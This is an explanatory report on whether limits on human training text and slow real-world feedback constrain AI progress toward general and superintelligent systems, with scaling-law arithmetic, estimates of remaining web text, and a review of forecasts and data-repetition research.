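# Limits of training data and real-world feedback on progress toward general and superintelligent AI

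## What it would mean for data or feedback to limit AI

Today's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems are large language models, which get their abilities from data. Developers train them on an enormous amount of writing, then refine them with examples and graded exercises. Training therefore uses up material that people have already produced. It also uses feedback, meaning information about whether an attempt at a task succeeded. An automatic check can provide this feedback in milliseconds, while a clinical trial may take years.

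Some forecasters expect AI to go from human level to far beyond it within about a year, because they expect AI systems to take over the research that improves them. Their critics reply that nobody can obtain the necessary data and feedback that fast. Both camps accept that AI already helps build AI, so they disagree mostly about speed.

### General AI and superintelligence

Neither general nor superintelligent AI has a settled definition. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, describes both informally, but well enough for judging a forecast. It describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as intelligent as a single human, meaning that it matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Current models already outperform people at many tasks, so the first AGI will be superhuman in some areas.

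They set a much higher bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI), which must outperform large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. In their example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and an ASI would reliably beat them in perhaps a tenth of the time. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo does not qualify because it excels in only one domain. A system that matched experts in every field without surpassing them would fall between AGI and ASI.

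An estimated date for AGI therefore does not also apply to ASI, and data may limit the two differently. Human writing records what people already know, so training on it can plausibly bring a model up to the median person's level. It is less clear that such training would let a model outperform ten thousand specialists on a question that none of them can answer.

### How developers make a model

In pretraining, the first stage, software splits the text into tokens, each about three quarters of an English word on average. The model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. After trillions of predictions, the model has learned grammar, facts, computer code and a fair amount of reasoning.

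Post-training makes this predictor useful. Developers show the model worked examples, people rate its answers, and the model practises tasks that a program can grade. This graded practice is called reinforcement learning (RL). The model makes many attempts, and a verifier, which is a program or procedure that decides whether an attempt succeeded, scores them. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. An RL environment is the simulated workplace, game or task set in which the model practises. Developers also use synthetic data, which comes from a model or simulator rather than from people.

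A model's parameters generally don't change after release. If the model fails at a customer's office, that failure affects its parameters only if someone records it and trains the model on it. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, counts continuous learning from new experience among the problems researchers still have to solve, according to the Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

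### Why computation alone runs into diminishing returns

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and the computation spent. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the standard version in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token of text it has not seen. E is the part of that error that no model can remove, because writing is never fully predictable. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers find the constants A, B, a and b by fitting the formula to many training runs. A/N^a is the error from having too small a model, and B/D^b is the error from having too little data. A training run takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

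Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the size term is therefore about 0.083 and the data term about 0.163, so the avoidable error is about 0.247.

If the developer had 100 times the computation but no new text, all the extra computation would have to go into a bigger model. The size term would fall to 0.017, the data term would stay the same, and the avoidable error would drop by 27%, to 0.181. Expanding the model and the text tenfold each would take the same computation and cut the avoidable error by half, to 0.124. Using a further hundredfold increase in computation on size alone would lower the error only from 0.181 to 0.167, and no model of any size could get below 0.163 without more text.

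These figures show a general pattern, not a forecast. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same law in 2024 and got a considerably smaller data term, though the floor remains. The formula also assumes fresh text of steady quality, and it predicts error on text, not skill at a job. Genewein and colleagues note that simple scaling laws have been highly predictive over a limited range but have broken down in some cases.

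Meanwhile, by their figures, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, which means a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years. They estimate that effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. This combines annual growth of 1.5 times in hardware performance, 2.5 times in spending and 3 times in algorithmic efficiency, with the product of 11.25 rounded down. The stock of human text is finite and grows far more slowly. Better algorithms could help, because a new method can change the constants and extract more from each token. Researchers call this sample efficiency and disagree about how far it can replace data.

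### Limits and frictions

A limit stops progress at some level no matter how much time and money anyone spends, while a friction makes progress slower or more expensive. Data is a limit for a developer with a fixed stock of text and a fixed way of learning from it, but it becomes a friction once the developer can buy more data or improve the method.

Theory sets a maximum on how much any intelligent system can learn from a given amount of data, as Genewein and colleagues point out. But people learn from a tiny fraction of the data that models need, so present systems are nowhere near that maximum, and almost all of the serious argument is about frictions that slow progress. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions eventually to bend any self-feeding growth into an S-shaped curve, but say nobody knows at what point. They think developers may get past a shortage of good data fairly smoothly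 by training models on their own interactions in simulation and in the real world. They also allow that the current approach may just as well run into its natural limits by the end of the decade.

A friction is enough to make a one-year forecast wrong. Suppose automated research could go from AGI to ASI in 12 months with unlimited data, but collecting data adds four six-month delays. ASI would still arrive, but after three years instead of one, and governments and companies would have three times as long to react.

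Forecasting models can easily overlook data as a separate limit. The AI Futures Project, which publishes regular AI forecasts, acknowledged in its August 2026 update that its model implicitly assumes progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, guesses that modelling data separately would push the forecast somewhat later, at least where synthetic data proves hard to rely on. The model has no data term, so it cannot be used to test his guess.

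### The fast scenario

In April 2025 the same group published *AI 2027*, the best-known fast scenario. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to boost AI research substantially, AI passes human level around mid-year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* breaks the argument into steps, with Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought as its main advocate.

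Advocates expect AI to automate coding first and then AI research as a whole. They expect this to come early because computers can check code and AI developers already employ the human experts. The result would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop their more capable successors.

Within a few months the automated researchers are producing synthetic data and RL environments for the next generation of models. This works best where checking an answer is easier than finding one. A model can write and attempt a huge number of mathematics problems, then train only on the solutions that pass a check. Models can also practice in simulations at machine speed, which is how DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours.

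The researchers then find a learning method about as sample-efficient as a human. Davidson expects this to happen quickly because people show it is possible. A teenager needs something like 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, while the driverless-car company Waymo needed many orders of magnitude more.

On this account, an AI that quickly learns law, computer games and drug prediction has probably mastered learning itself, and it needs only a small sample of human work or real deployment to confirm that its method works in other fields. It then becomes superhuman within months, and can transform the world less than a year after it automates its own improvement.

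Developers are accordingly spending billions of dollars a year on outside data, by Transformer's estimate, and Davidson expects the market to find a way around any shortage. Still, the scenario depends heavily on the efficient learner, without which every new field requires its own large supply of data. The human example proves that such learning is possible, but it gives little indication of how long developers would take to find it.

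### The slow view

Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), thinks that data will slow the process at its first step. He told Transformer that AI research requires many skills that take experience to acquire, including designing experiments, judging which ideas are worth pursuing, coordinating dozens of parallel projects, and running very large computing clusters. Much of that knowledge is unrecorded in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run, so a model could not learn it from existing data, however sample-efficient the model was.

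People could create the data, but slowly. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, narrating the work and answering the AI's questions. He suspects that developers would need months of recordings, that the first attempt would fail, and that learning to use this unfamiliar kind of data would take more time. Small delays like these could add several years to the takeoff. He also doubts that automated researchers will be especially good at inventing new paradigms, which the fast scenario requires them to do.

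Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds RL environments for several leading AI developers, describes a similar shortage. The company needs specialists in attacking AI systems to design its security tasks, but the number available to hire is limited. He warns that rushing the work produces "slop". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need vast numbers of recorded expert performances in every field. On this view, synthetic data doesn't easily solve the problem, because a model that understands messy real-world settings poorly will also simulate them poorly.

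The slow view also has a weakness, because it assumes that future systems will need data on roughly today's scale. An efficient learner would need far less of Reed's footage. However, supporters of the slow view can point to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI currently completes much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks (standardised tests) and forecasts based on them imply, and that the gap is widening.

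### Dated forecasts

The AI Futures Project estimates when AI will reach several milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher meets the same standard for the company's whole research staff. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

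These forecasts have changed a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected the Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, notes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Lifland's median for that milestone had been about 2030. Mowshowitz puts the chance of it arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

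The main cause of the November shift was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but outsiders cannot check this inference because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Many premises behind the short forecasts are still strongly disputed, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

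Hassabis has also shortened his forecast. In December 2025 he said AGI could still be five to ten years away, and he now expects it in 2028 or 2029, Tom's Guide reports.

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
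| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, in Tom's Guide | 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |

These rows are hard to compare because of their assumptions as well as their milestones. The AI Futures Project's dates, for example, assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a pause by governments or companies would not prove them wrong.

A forecasting model's output can also differ from its author's opinion, so AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* separates the two. At the time of *AI 2027*, the group's model gave a date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while Lifland's own median was 2030.

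### Questions for judging a forecast

Someone who has to judge a one-year forecast can work through these questions in order:

1. How much human text is left, and when will training runs have used it?
2. How far can developers stretch that stock by repeating it and by generating more?
3. Can better learning methods replace the missing data, and how soon?
4. What can a model learn from tasks that a program grades, and does the skill carry over to tasks that no program can grade?
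5. How long does feedback from physical things, people and institutions take to arrive?
6. When a company claims that AI is improving itself, what exactly has it measured?
7. Would the improvement loop keep speeding up without more people, computation or other outside inputs?
8. What does a gain on a benchmark measure?
9. How much of that gain appears when people use the system for real work?

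## Estimating how much human text is left

Most discussion of how much text remains relies on one estimate from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) forecast that training would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. A revised version with the same title (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and forecast that, if trends continued, a single training run would use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

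### Measuring the indexed web

The indexed web is the set of pages that search engines list. To estimate its size, Villalobos and colleagues chose 100 words, some common and some rare, and measured the share of pages containing each word in a large collection of clean web pages. They then recorded how many results Google reported for each word. If a word appears on 1% of the pages in the collection and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Estimates from the 100 words varied widely, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

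At about 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token, the central values give roughly 440 trillion tokens. The published estimate, calculated from ranges rather than single values, is 510 trillion, with a range of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

The page count is rough for two reasons. Google's programming interface, which the team used, reports about twice as many results as its website does for the same words. The reference collection may also contain too much English. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a free web archive that most developers draw on, are in English, while another survey puts the share for the whole web at 20%. Correcting for the excess English would multiply the estimate by at most 2.25.

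Common Crawl is smaller than Google's index. Villalobos and colleagues counted 75 billion distinct addresses in the archive. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports more than 300 billion pages and more than 100 trillion tokens. The page count is presumably higher because Common Crawl revisits the same addresses. The archive adds 3 to 5 billion pages a month, but the stock of text may grow more slowly than that suggests, since Google's index showed no upward trend over the previous decade. Pages also disappear, and most studies find that 2% to 16% of links break each year.

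### Adjusting for quality and repetition

Much of the text on the web is too low in quality to train on. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 10% to 40% of web text would remain after good filtering. They then multiplied their estimate by two to five, because a model can keep learning from the same text over several passes.

Middle values from each range give a rough estimate. A fifth of 510 trillion tokens is about 100 trillion, and counting each token three times gives about 300 trillion. The 90% interval is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

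The headline number therefore includes repeats and represents only about 100 trillion distinct tokens. This matters when comparing the stock with a developer's training set, because Epoch AI's database counts each piece of data once, however many times the model reads it (Our World in Data, 2026).

### Projecting when training would use it all

On the demand side, Villalobos and colleagues gave equal weight to two projections. The first extends the past growth of training sets. The second starts from computation, using the rule that a run with N parameters and D tokens takes C = 6ND operations. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best use of a fixed amount of computation is about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/20 gives:

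D = √(20C/6)

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The formula gives about 41 trillion tokens for a run of this size. For a run a hundred times as large, at 5 × 10^28 operations, it gives about 410 trillion, close to the 400 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues expected the usable stock to reach by the time runs were that large.

Epoch AI finds that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. A hundredfold increase at that pace takes 2.9 years. Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the text would run out in spring 2028. The published median is also 2028.

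The date is less uncertain than the stock because computation grows so fast. The text needed for training grows only with the square root of computation, so ten times as much text is enough for a hundred times as much computation. But at fivefold annual growth, computation increases a hundredfold in under three years. The 90% interval for the usable stock runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, and the same calculation gives August 2026 for the low end and mid-2029 for the high end.

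Many developers train smaller models on more text per parameter than the 20-to-1 rule recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Researchers call this overtraining. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter. The table shows how overtraining changes the worked example.

| Tokens per parameter | Text for a run of 5 × 10^26 operations | Operations at which a run needs 410 trillion tokens | Time after Grok 4 at fivefold annual growth |
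|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41 trillion | 5 × 10^28 | 2.9 years |
| 100 | 91 trillion | 1 × 10^28 | 1.9 years |
| 200 | 129 trillion | 5 × 10^27 | 1.4 years |
| 2,000 | 408 trillion | 5 × 10^26 | None |

Each fivefold increase in tokens per parameter brings the date of full use forward by a year. The fuller model by Villalobos and colleagues gave similar results, with full use in 2027 for fivefold overtraining and in 2025 for hundredfold. They found that hundredfold overtraining could be the most profitable choice under some assumptions about demand. In practice, the largest models tend to be less overtrained than small ones because overtraining a large model costs so much.

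Progress would continue after a training run had used all the available human text. A developer could enlarge the model without adding text, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate could deliver gains equivalent to up to another hundredfold of ordinary scaling. These gains would require 100 to 1,000 times more computation and would shrink over three to six years before reaching a plateau.

### What the 2022 forecast got wrong

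The 2022 version estimated the stock of high-quality text at 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens, with a range of about 6 to 21 trillion tokens. It counted books, scientific papers, news, code and a selected part of the web. It projected that this stock would almost surely run out before 2027, with a median estimate of 2024.

Two findings explain most of the estimate's later increase from about 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens. Other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could train a better model than hand-picked collections, which raised the estimated stock of high-quality text about fivefold. Experiments with repeated text raised it another two- to fivefold.

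The old forecast of demand held up fairly well. Llama 3 passed 11 trillion tokens in April 2024, close to the predicted date, and Llama 4 passed the top of the predicted range in 2025, with 30 trillion. Training continued because developers had found more usable text than the forecasters had counted. The current estimate could also undercount usable text if someone finds a better filter, so it is safer to read 2028 as the date for today's methods.

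### What developers have disclosed

Epoch AI lists training-set sizes up to August 2025. Its figures for that year include 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3, 30 trillion for Meta's Llama 4, 23 trillion for Zhipu AI's GLM 4.5 and 16 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K2. Totals disclosed in 2026 are in the same range. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports more than 32 trillion tokens, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports 17 trillion. Some of these totals include synthetic text, so they overstate the amount of human writing used.

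Qwen3's training set is about a third of the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens behind the Epoch estimate. Epoch AI puts the long-run growth of language datasets at 3.7 times a year, but Qwen3's training set was only 2.4 times the size of Llama 3's from a year earlier, and the 2026 figures are no higher. We can't tell from these numbers whether developers are short of good text or have found better uses for their money. The numbers also come mostly from companies that release their models openly, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their training sets.

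The open model Qwen3 used about a hundredth as much computation as Grok 4, but its training set was nearly as large as the 41 trillion tokens in the worked example. Because Qwen3 is a sparse model, it uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters on any one token. It was therefore trained on about 1,600 tokens per active parameter, 80 times the usual ratio of 20 to 1. At Qwen3's ratio, a run the size of Grok 4 would need about 370 trillion tokens, more than the entire stock of 300 trillion. The 20-to-1 rule came from models that use every parameter on every token, so a developer who builds a very large sparse model may run short of text well before 2028.

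### Blocking, licences and machine-written pages

The Epoch estimate counts pages that a search engine can index, whether or not their owners allow AI training, and many owners now refuse. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited 14,000 websites and examined C4, a widely used training set drawn from Common Crawl. Within a year, owners had used robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid, to put about 5% of C4's tokens off limits. Among the most important and best-maintained sources, the share was about 28%. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4's tokens. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites.

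Even if developers lost 45% of the stock, the date in the worked example would come only about nine months earlier. But the best sources would lose the most, so counting tokens understates the harm. However, robots.txt is only a request, and blocking doesn't affect copies that developers already hold. So far, the main effect of blocking has probably been to make new writing harder to get.

Copyright could make much more text unavailable for training. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on whether training on books was fair use, the exception in American copyright law for some unlicensed copying. Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use but its library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but wrote that other authors might win if they could show that AI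 output harms the market for their work.

If courts required permission for everything, little text would be available to developers without new licences. The Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, holds 8 terabytes, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*. At 4 bytes per token, that is about 2 trillion tokens, an eighteenth of Qwen3's training set. Licensing deals would add to this, but each would add little. Google reportedly pays the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that everything ever posted there comes to about 600 billion tokens.

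Counting words does not distinguish human text from machine-written text. In 2025, the marketing firm Graphite ran detection software on a sample of English-language articles and classified about half of the new ones as machine-written. Detectors make mistakes, so the share is uncertain. *Future of AI Models* (Satharasi and Iyengar, 2025) found that text in large datasets had been growing more alike even before the public had language models, probably because of older translation software. Using archives from before late 2022 avoids most of this problem, but repeating Epoch's measurement today would count a lot of machine text as human.

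### Private text, audio and video

Private text is the most obvious addition. Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much people have written on several platforms, then divided each total by the platform's share of web traffic to estimate the amount on all platforms. Facebook's figures, about 100 trillion tokens and 3.6% of traffic, give about 3,000 trillion tokens, while Reddit's give only 140 trillion. The average across the sampled platforms is 760 trillion. Messaging apps hold a similar amount. Meta's apps alone carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, or about 165 trillion tokens a year.

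Adding text from platforms and messages would bring the raw total to about 3,000 trillion tokens but would delay full use by only a year and a half. Three times as much text supports nine times as much computation, and at fivefold annual growth, computation increases that much in about 1.4 years. Villalobos and colleagues also doubt that any developer could use this material, because competing companies hold it, users never agreed to training, and chat is probably worse training data than web text.

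*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites a much higher figure, putting the private web at a hundred times the size of the public one. But that figure includes health data and financial records, much of which is not continuous writing that models can learn language from. Such records may be useful for particular tasks without adding much to general pretraining.

Pictures and video are harder to convert into tokens than text. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that an image or a second of video carries about as much information as 30 tokens of text. On that assumption, ten years of the world's photographs come to a few hundred trillion tokens, and online video to about 1,000 trillion. Audio adds less, because people speak at no more than about 4 or 5 tokens a second. Users upload about a trillion seconds of video to YouTube a year, so speech in those videos can add at most about 5 trillion tokens.

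Video, however, is much easier to produce than text. Manufacturers made 7 billion image sensors in 2020, and if all of them recorded for a year, they would capture about a thousand times as much video as the web now holds. Ten million people typing full time for a year would produce only about 70 trillion words, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Nobody has established how much ordinary footage would improve a model's reasoning or its knowledge of law.

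### Why demand may not follow computation

The forecast's assumption most likely to be wrong is that developers will keep putting their extra computation into pretraining. Since 2024 they have moved a growing share of it to post-training, especially reinforcement learning, which needs far less human text.

If half of a run's computation goes to post-training, the run needs 29% less text, and the date in the worked example moves about five months later. If pretraining gets only a tenth of the computation, the date moves about 17 months later. A constant split delays the date by a fixed amount, so the delay can keep growing only if pretraining's share keeps shrinking.

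Pretraining has grown less steadily than the forecast assumed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in that growth to a shortage of chips and to researchers finding more efficient ways to turn computation into performance. A pretraining run of 10^27 operations would have needed at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips that OpenAI had at the time. Grok 4 is still the largest run Epoch AI knows of. If there has been no larger run, and fivefold growth resumes from late 2026, the text would last until the second half of 2029.

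Growth may not return to that rate. Epoch AI expects longer construction times to slow it, since data centres that draw more than a gigawatt usually take several years to build, and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two. If computation grew threefold a year from Grok 4, natural text would run out in autumn 2029. Vladimir Nesov also forecasts in *Slowdown After 2028* that it will run out around 2029, about when he expects companies to run out of money for faster growth.

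Judging a forecast therefore requires knowing how much computation it assigns to pretraining. A scenario in which automated researchers rely on RL could continue well past 2028 without exhausting the text on the web. Progress would depend on what models can learn from graded tasks, so a large remaining stock of text would not be evidence for the scenario.

### Claims that the data has run out

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in December 2024 that the world had reached "peak data". A few weeks later Elon Musk, who owns xAI, claimed AI training had already exhausted all human data. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes both statements, arguing that they misdescribe what is happening. OpenMined builds software that gives researchers access to private data, so it has an interest in the answer too.

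Musk's claim is wrong if he meant all human writing. The largest training set a developer disclosed in 2025 was about 7% of Epoch's estimate for the indexed web, before filtering, and that estimate leaves out private messages and most social media. The claim is more reasonable if he meant only books, papers and other carefully chosen sources, because training sets had outgrown the 2022 estimate of that stock by 2024.

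Sutskever's phrase fits the numbers better, because growth in the stock of text can slow long before anyone has used it all, and the public web adds text far more slowly than companies add computation. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the Epoch estimate, told Fortune (2024) that data is "a serious bottleneck" because a developer who reaches the limit can no longer scale models efficiently. The leading companies may be closer to that limit than the disclosed figures suggest, and outsiders won't know until those companies publish the size of their training sets.

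## Stretching a fixed stock by repeating and generating text

A developer that has trained on all of its good text once can train on it again, or use a model to write more. Repetition works well for a few passes and then stops helping. The usefulness of generated text is harder to judge, because it may add little to what was already in the model's training data.

### What a repeated token is worth

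Most estimates of the value of repetition start from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, in some cases for up to 1,500 passes over the same text. Their formula converts repeated text into the amount of fresh text that would have helped the model equally:

D' = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

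U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, so R = 3 for four passes. D' replaces D in the scaling law. The constant R* controls how fast repeats lose their value, and Muennighoff and colleagues estimated it at 15.39 from 182 training runs. At that value, each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before.

Four passes over a trillion tokens are worth about 3.7 trillion fresh tokens. The first pass contributes 1 trillion, and the three repeats contribute 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39)), or 2.73 trillion. Forty passes take ten times as much computation as four but are worth 15.2 trillion fresh tokens. No number of passes is worth more than 16.4 trillion.

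The experiments support the formula well when data is repeated only a few times. A model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its error was only 0.5% higher than when the same model made one pass over 178 billion. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that computer code could replace up to half of the text without hurting performance on ordinary language tasks. This can double the supply, but only for a developer that has not already used the code.

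The usual estimate of 300 trillion tokens is based on roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens. Forty passes over those would be equivalent to about 1,500 trillion distinct tokens, or five times the usual estimate. Because the amount of text needed grows with the square root of computation, this would be enough for a 25-fold increase in computation, or two years of fivefold annual growth.

### When repetition does harm

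In this formula, an extra pass may add nothing but never makes the model worse. Real models do get worse after enough passes because they overfit, memorising details of the training text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. Muennighoff and colleagues excluded runs they had identified as overfitted from their estimate, and the formula badly underestimated the error of models trained for 44 passes.

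Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count each repeated token as fresh and then add a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(U(1 + R))^b + P·R·N/U

The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. P was about 0.023 with ordinary training settings. For 200 million unique tokens, going from one pass to eight cuts the data term by 0.83. Overfitting cancels 0.20 of that reduction for a model with 250 million parameters, and 0.81, almost all of it, for a model with a billion. By the same formula, the larger model would do better with four passes than with eight.

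This changes how a developer should use extra computation. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced that advice to a baseline taken from other researchers' training runs. When they recalculated it from Muennighoff's own runs, the advice reversed to favor larger models and fewer passes. They also tested both approaches with 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation, comparing the models' perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better). The model chosen using the older formula, with 950 million parameters and seven passes, reached a perplexity of 19.3. Their own choice, with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, reached 17.7.

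R* also depends on the data and the training settings. Lovelace and colleagues re-estimated it for several sets of runs, and the table shows what each estimate implies.

| Runs used to estimate R* | R* | Value of 4 passes, in fresh sets | 16 passes | 40 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace and colleagues, ordinary settings | 7.75 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, strong weight decay | 13.97 | 3.7 | 10.2 | 14.1 |
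| Muennighoff and colleagues, original estimate | 15.39 | 3.7 | 10.6 | 15.2 |
| Muennighoff's runs, recalculated by Lovelace and colleagues | 38.71 | 3.9 | 13.4 | 25.6 |

The estimates nearly agree for four passes but differ threefold for forty. Lovelace and colleagues trained for at most 16 passes, so the last column extrapolates beyond their results. A forecast is fairly reliable if it assumes only a handful of passes, but if it assumes dozens, it depends heavily on a poorly known constant.

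In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) explain the damage differently. Their overfitting term depends on the size of the model and the amount of unique data, and extra passes don't increase it. The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because Bryant and Liu record the lowest error a model reaches at any point in training, whereas Lovelace and colleagues record the error at the end. Stopping training at the right moment prevents the harm from further passes, but not the harm from using a model too large for its data. Bryant and Liu's formula predicted the results of held-out runs most accurately in 16 of their 18 tests, which covered image recognition and physics simulation as well as text.

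### Getting more from each pass

Developers can reduce overfitting by changing how they train a model. The best-tested change is stronger weight decay, which pulls the model's parameters toward zero during training and so makes memorisation harder. In Lovelace and colleagues' experiments, raising weight decay tenfold cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. It also made models slightly worse when they were trained on the text only once, so it helps only when text is scarce.

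Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could become with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. With standard methods, the lowest error was 3.75, even with the best model size and number of passes through the text. Their largest models did best with weight decay set to about 30 times the usual value, which let a 1.4-billion-parameter model do as well as standard training would have done with 2.09 times as much text.

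The researchers then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns from the same text, so the average does better than any one of them. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters matched standard training on 3.75 times as much text. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size. The standard method already included repetition, so these gains are in addition to those from repeating text.

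Running five large models takes a lot of compute, but Kim and colleagues used distillation to shrink such an ensemble into one model. They generated text from an ensemble of eight models with 300 million parameters each, then trained one new model of that size on this text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. Distillation moves the extra compute from use to training.

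The paper reports a much larger gain in mathematics, but this result needs more caution. The researchers continued training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion. The paper describes this as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. However, the single model used settings from an earlier study, and reducing the batch size (the amount of text processed before each adjustment) raised the 4-billion-token result from 30.6% to 34.5%. A better-tuned run on all 73 billion tokens might have scored well above the ensemble.

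In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used strong weight decay and also trained the model to predict the next token in copies of the text with random tokens hidden. They estimate that adding these copies helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text, for training sets of 200 to 400 million tokens. The effect on benchmarks is less clear. The biggest gain was 10 percentage points, on a set of yes-or-no questions, but the starting score was 45%, worse than random guessing.

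### How far these results extend

These experiments are tiny by industrial standards. Kim and colleagues trained models from scratch on at most 1.6 billion tokens, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 22,000 times as many. Kim and colleagues predict that their gains will persist with more text, but they base this on four dataset sizes and on limits they had already extrapolated from other curves.

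Two formulas that work well on small experiments can disagree completely at full scale. By Kim and colleagues' estimate, error would level off at about 1.9 with unlimited text and computation. Xu and colleagues use a formula in which the value of extra text depends on the size of the model, since a small model can't make use of all the text it gets. Their formula fits Kim's measurements better than older ones do, and it predicted the results of their own larger runs with about a fifth of the standard scaling law's error. For an infinitely large model trained with strong weight decay, their estimate is:

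L = 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125

U is measured in billions of tokens. At 30 trillion tokens, the formula gives an error of about 0.93, half of Kim's minimum. Both teams used the same collection of web text, and differences in how they split it into tokens might explain some of the gap, but not a factor of two. At least one of the formulas must fail somewhere between a billion tokens and the trillions that companies use.

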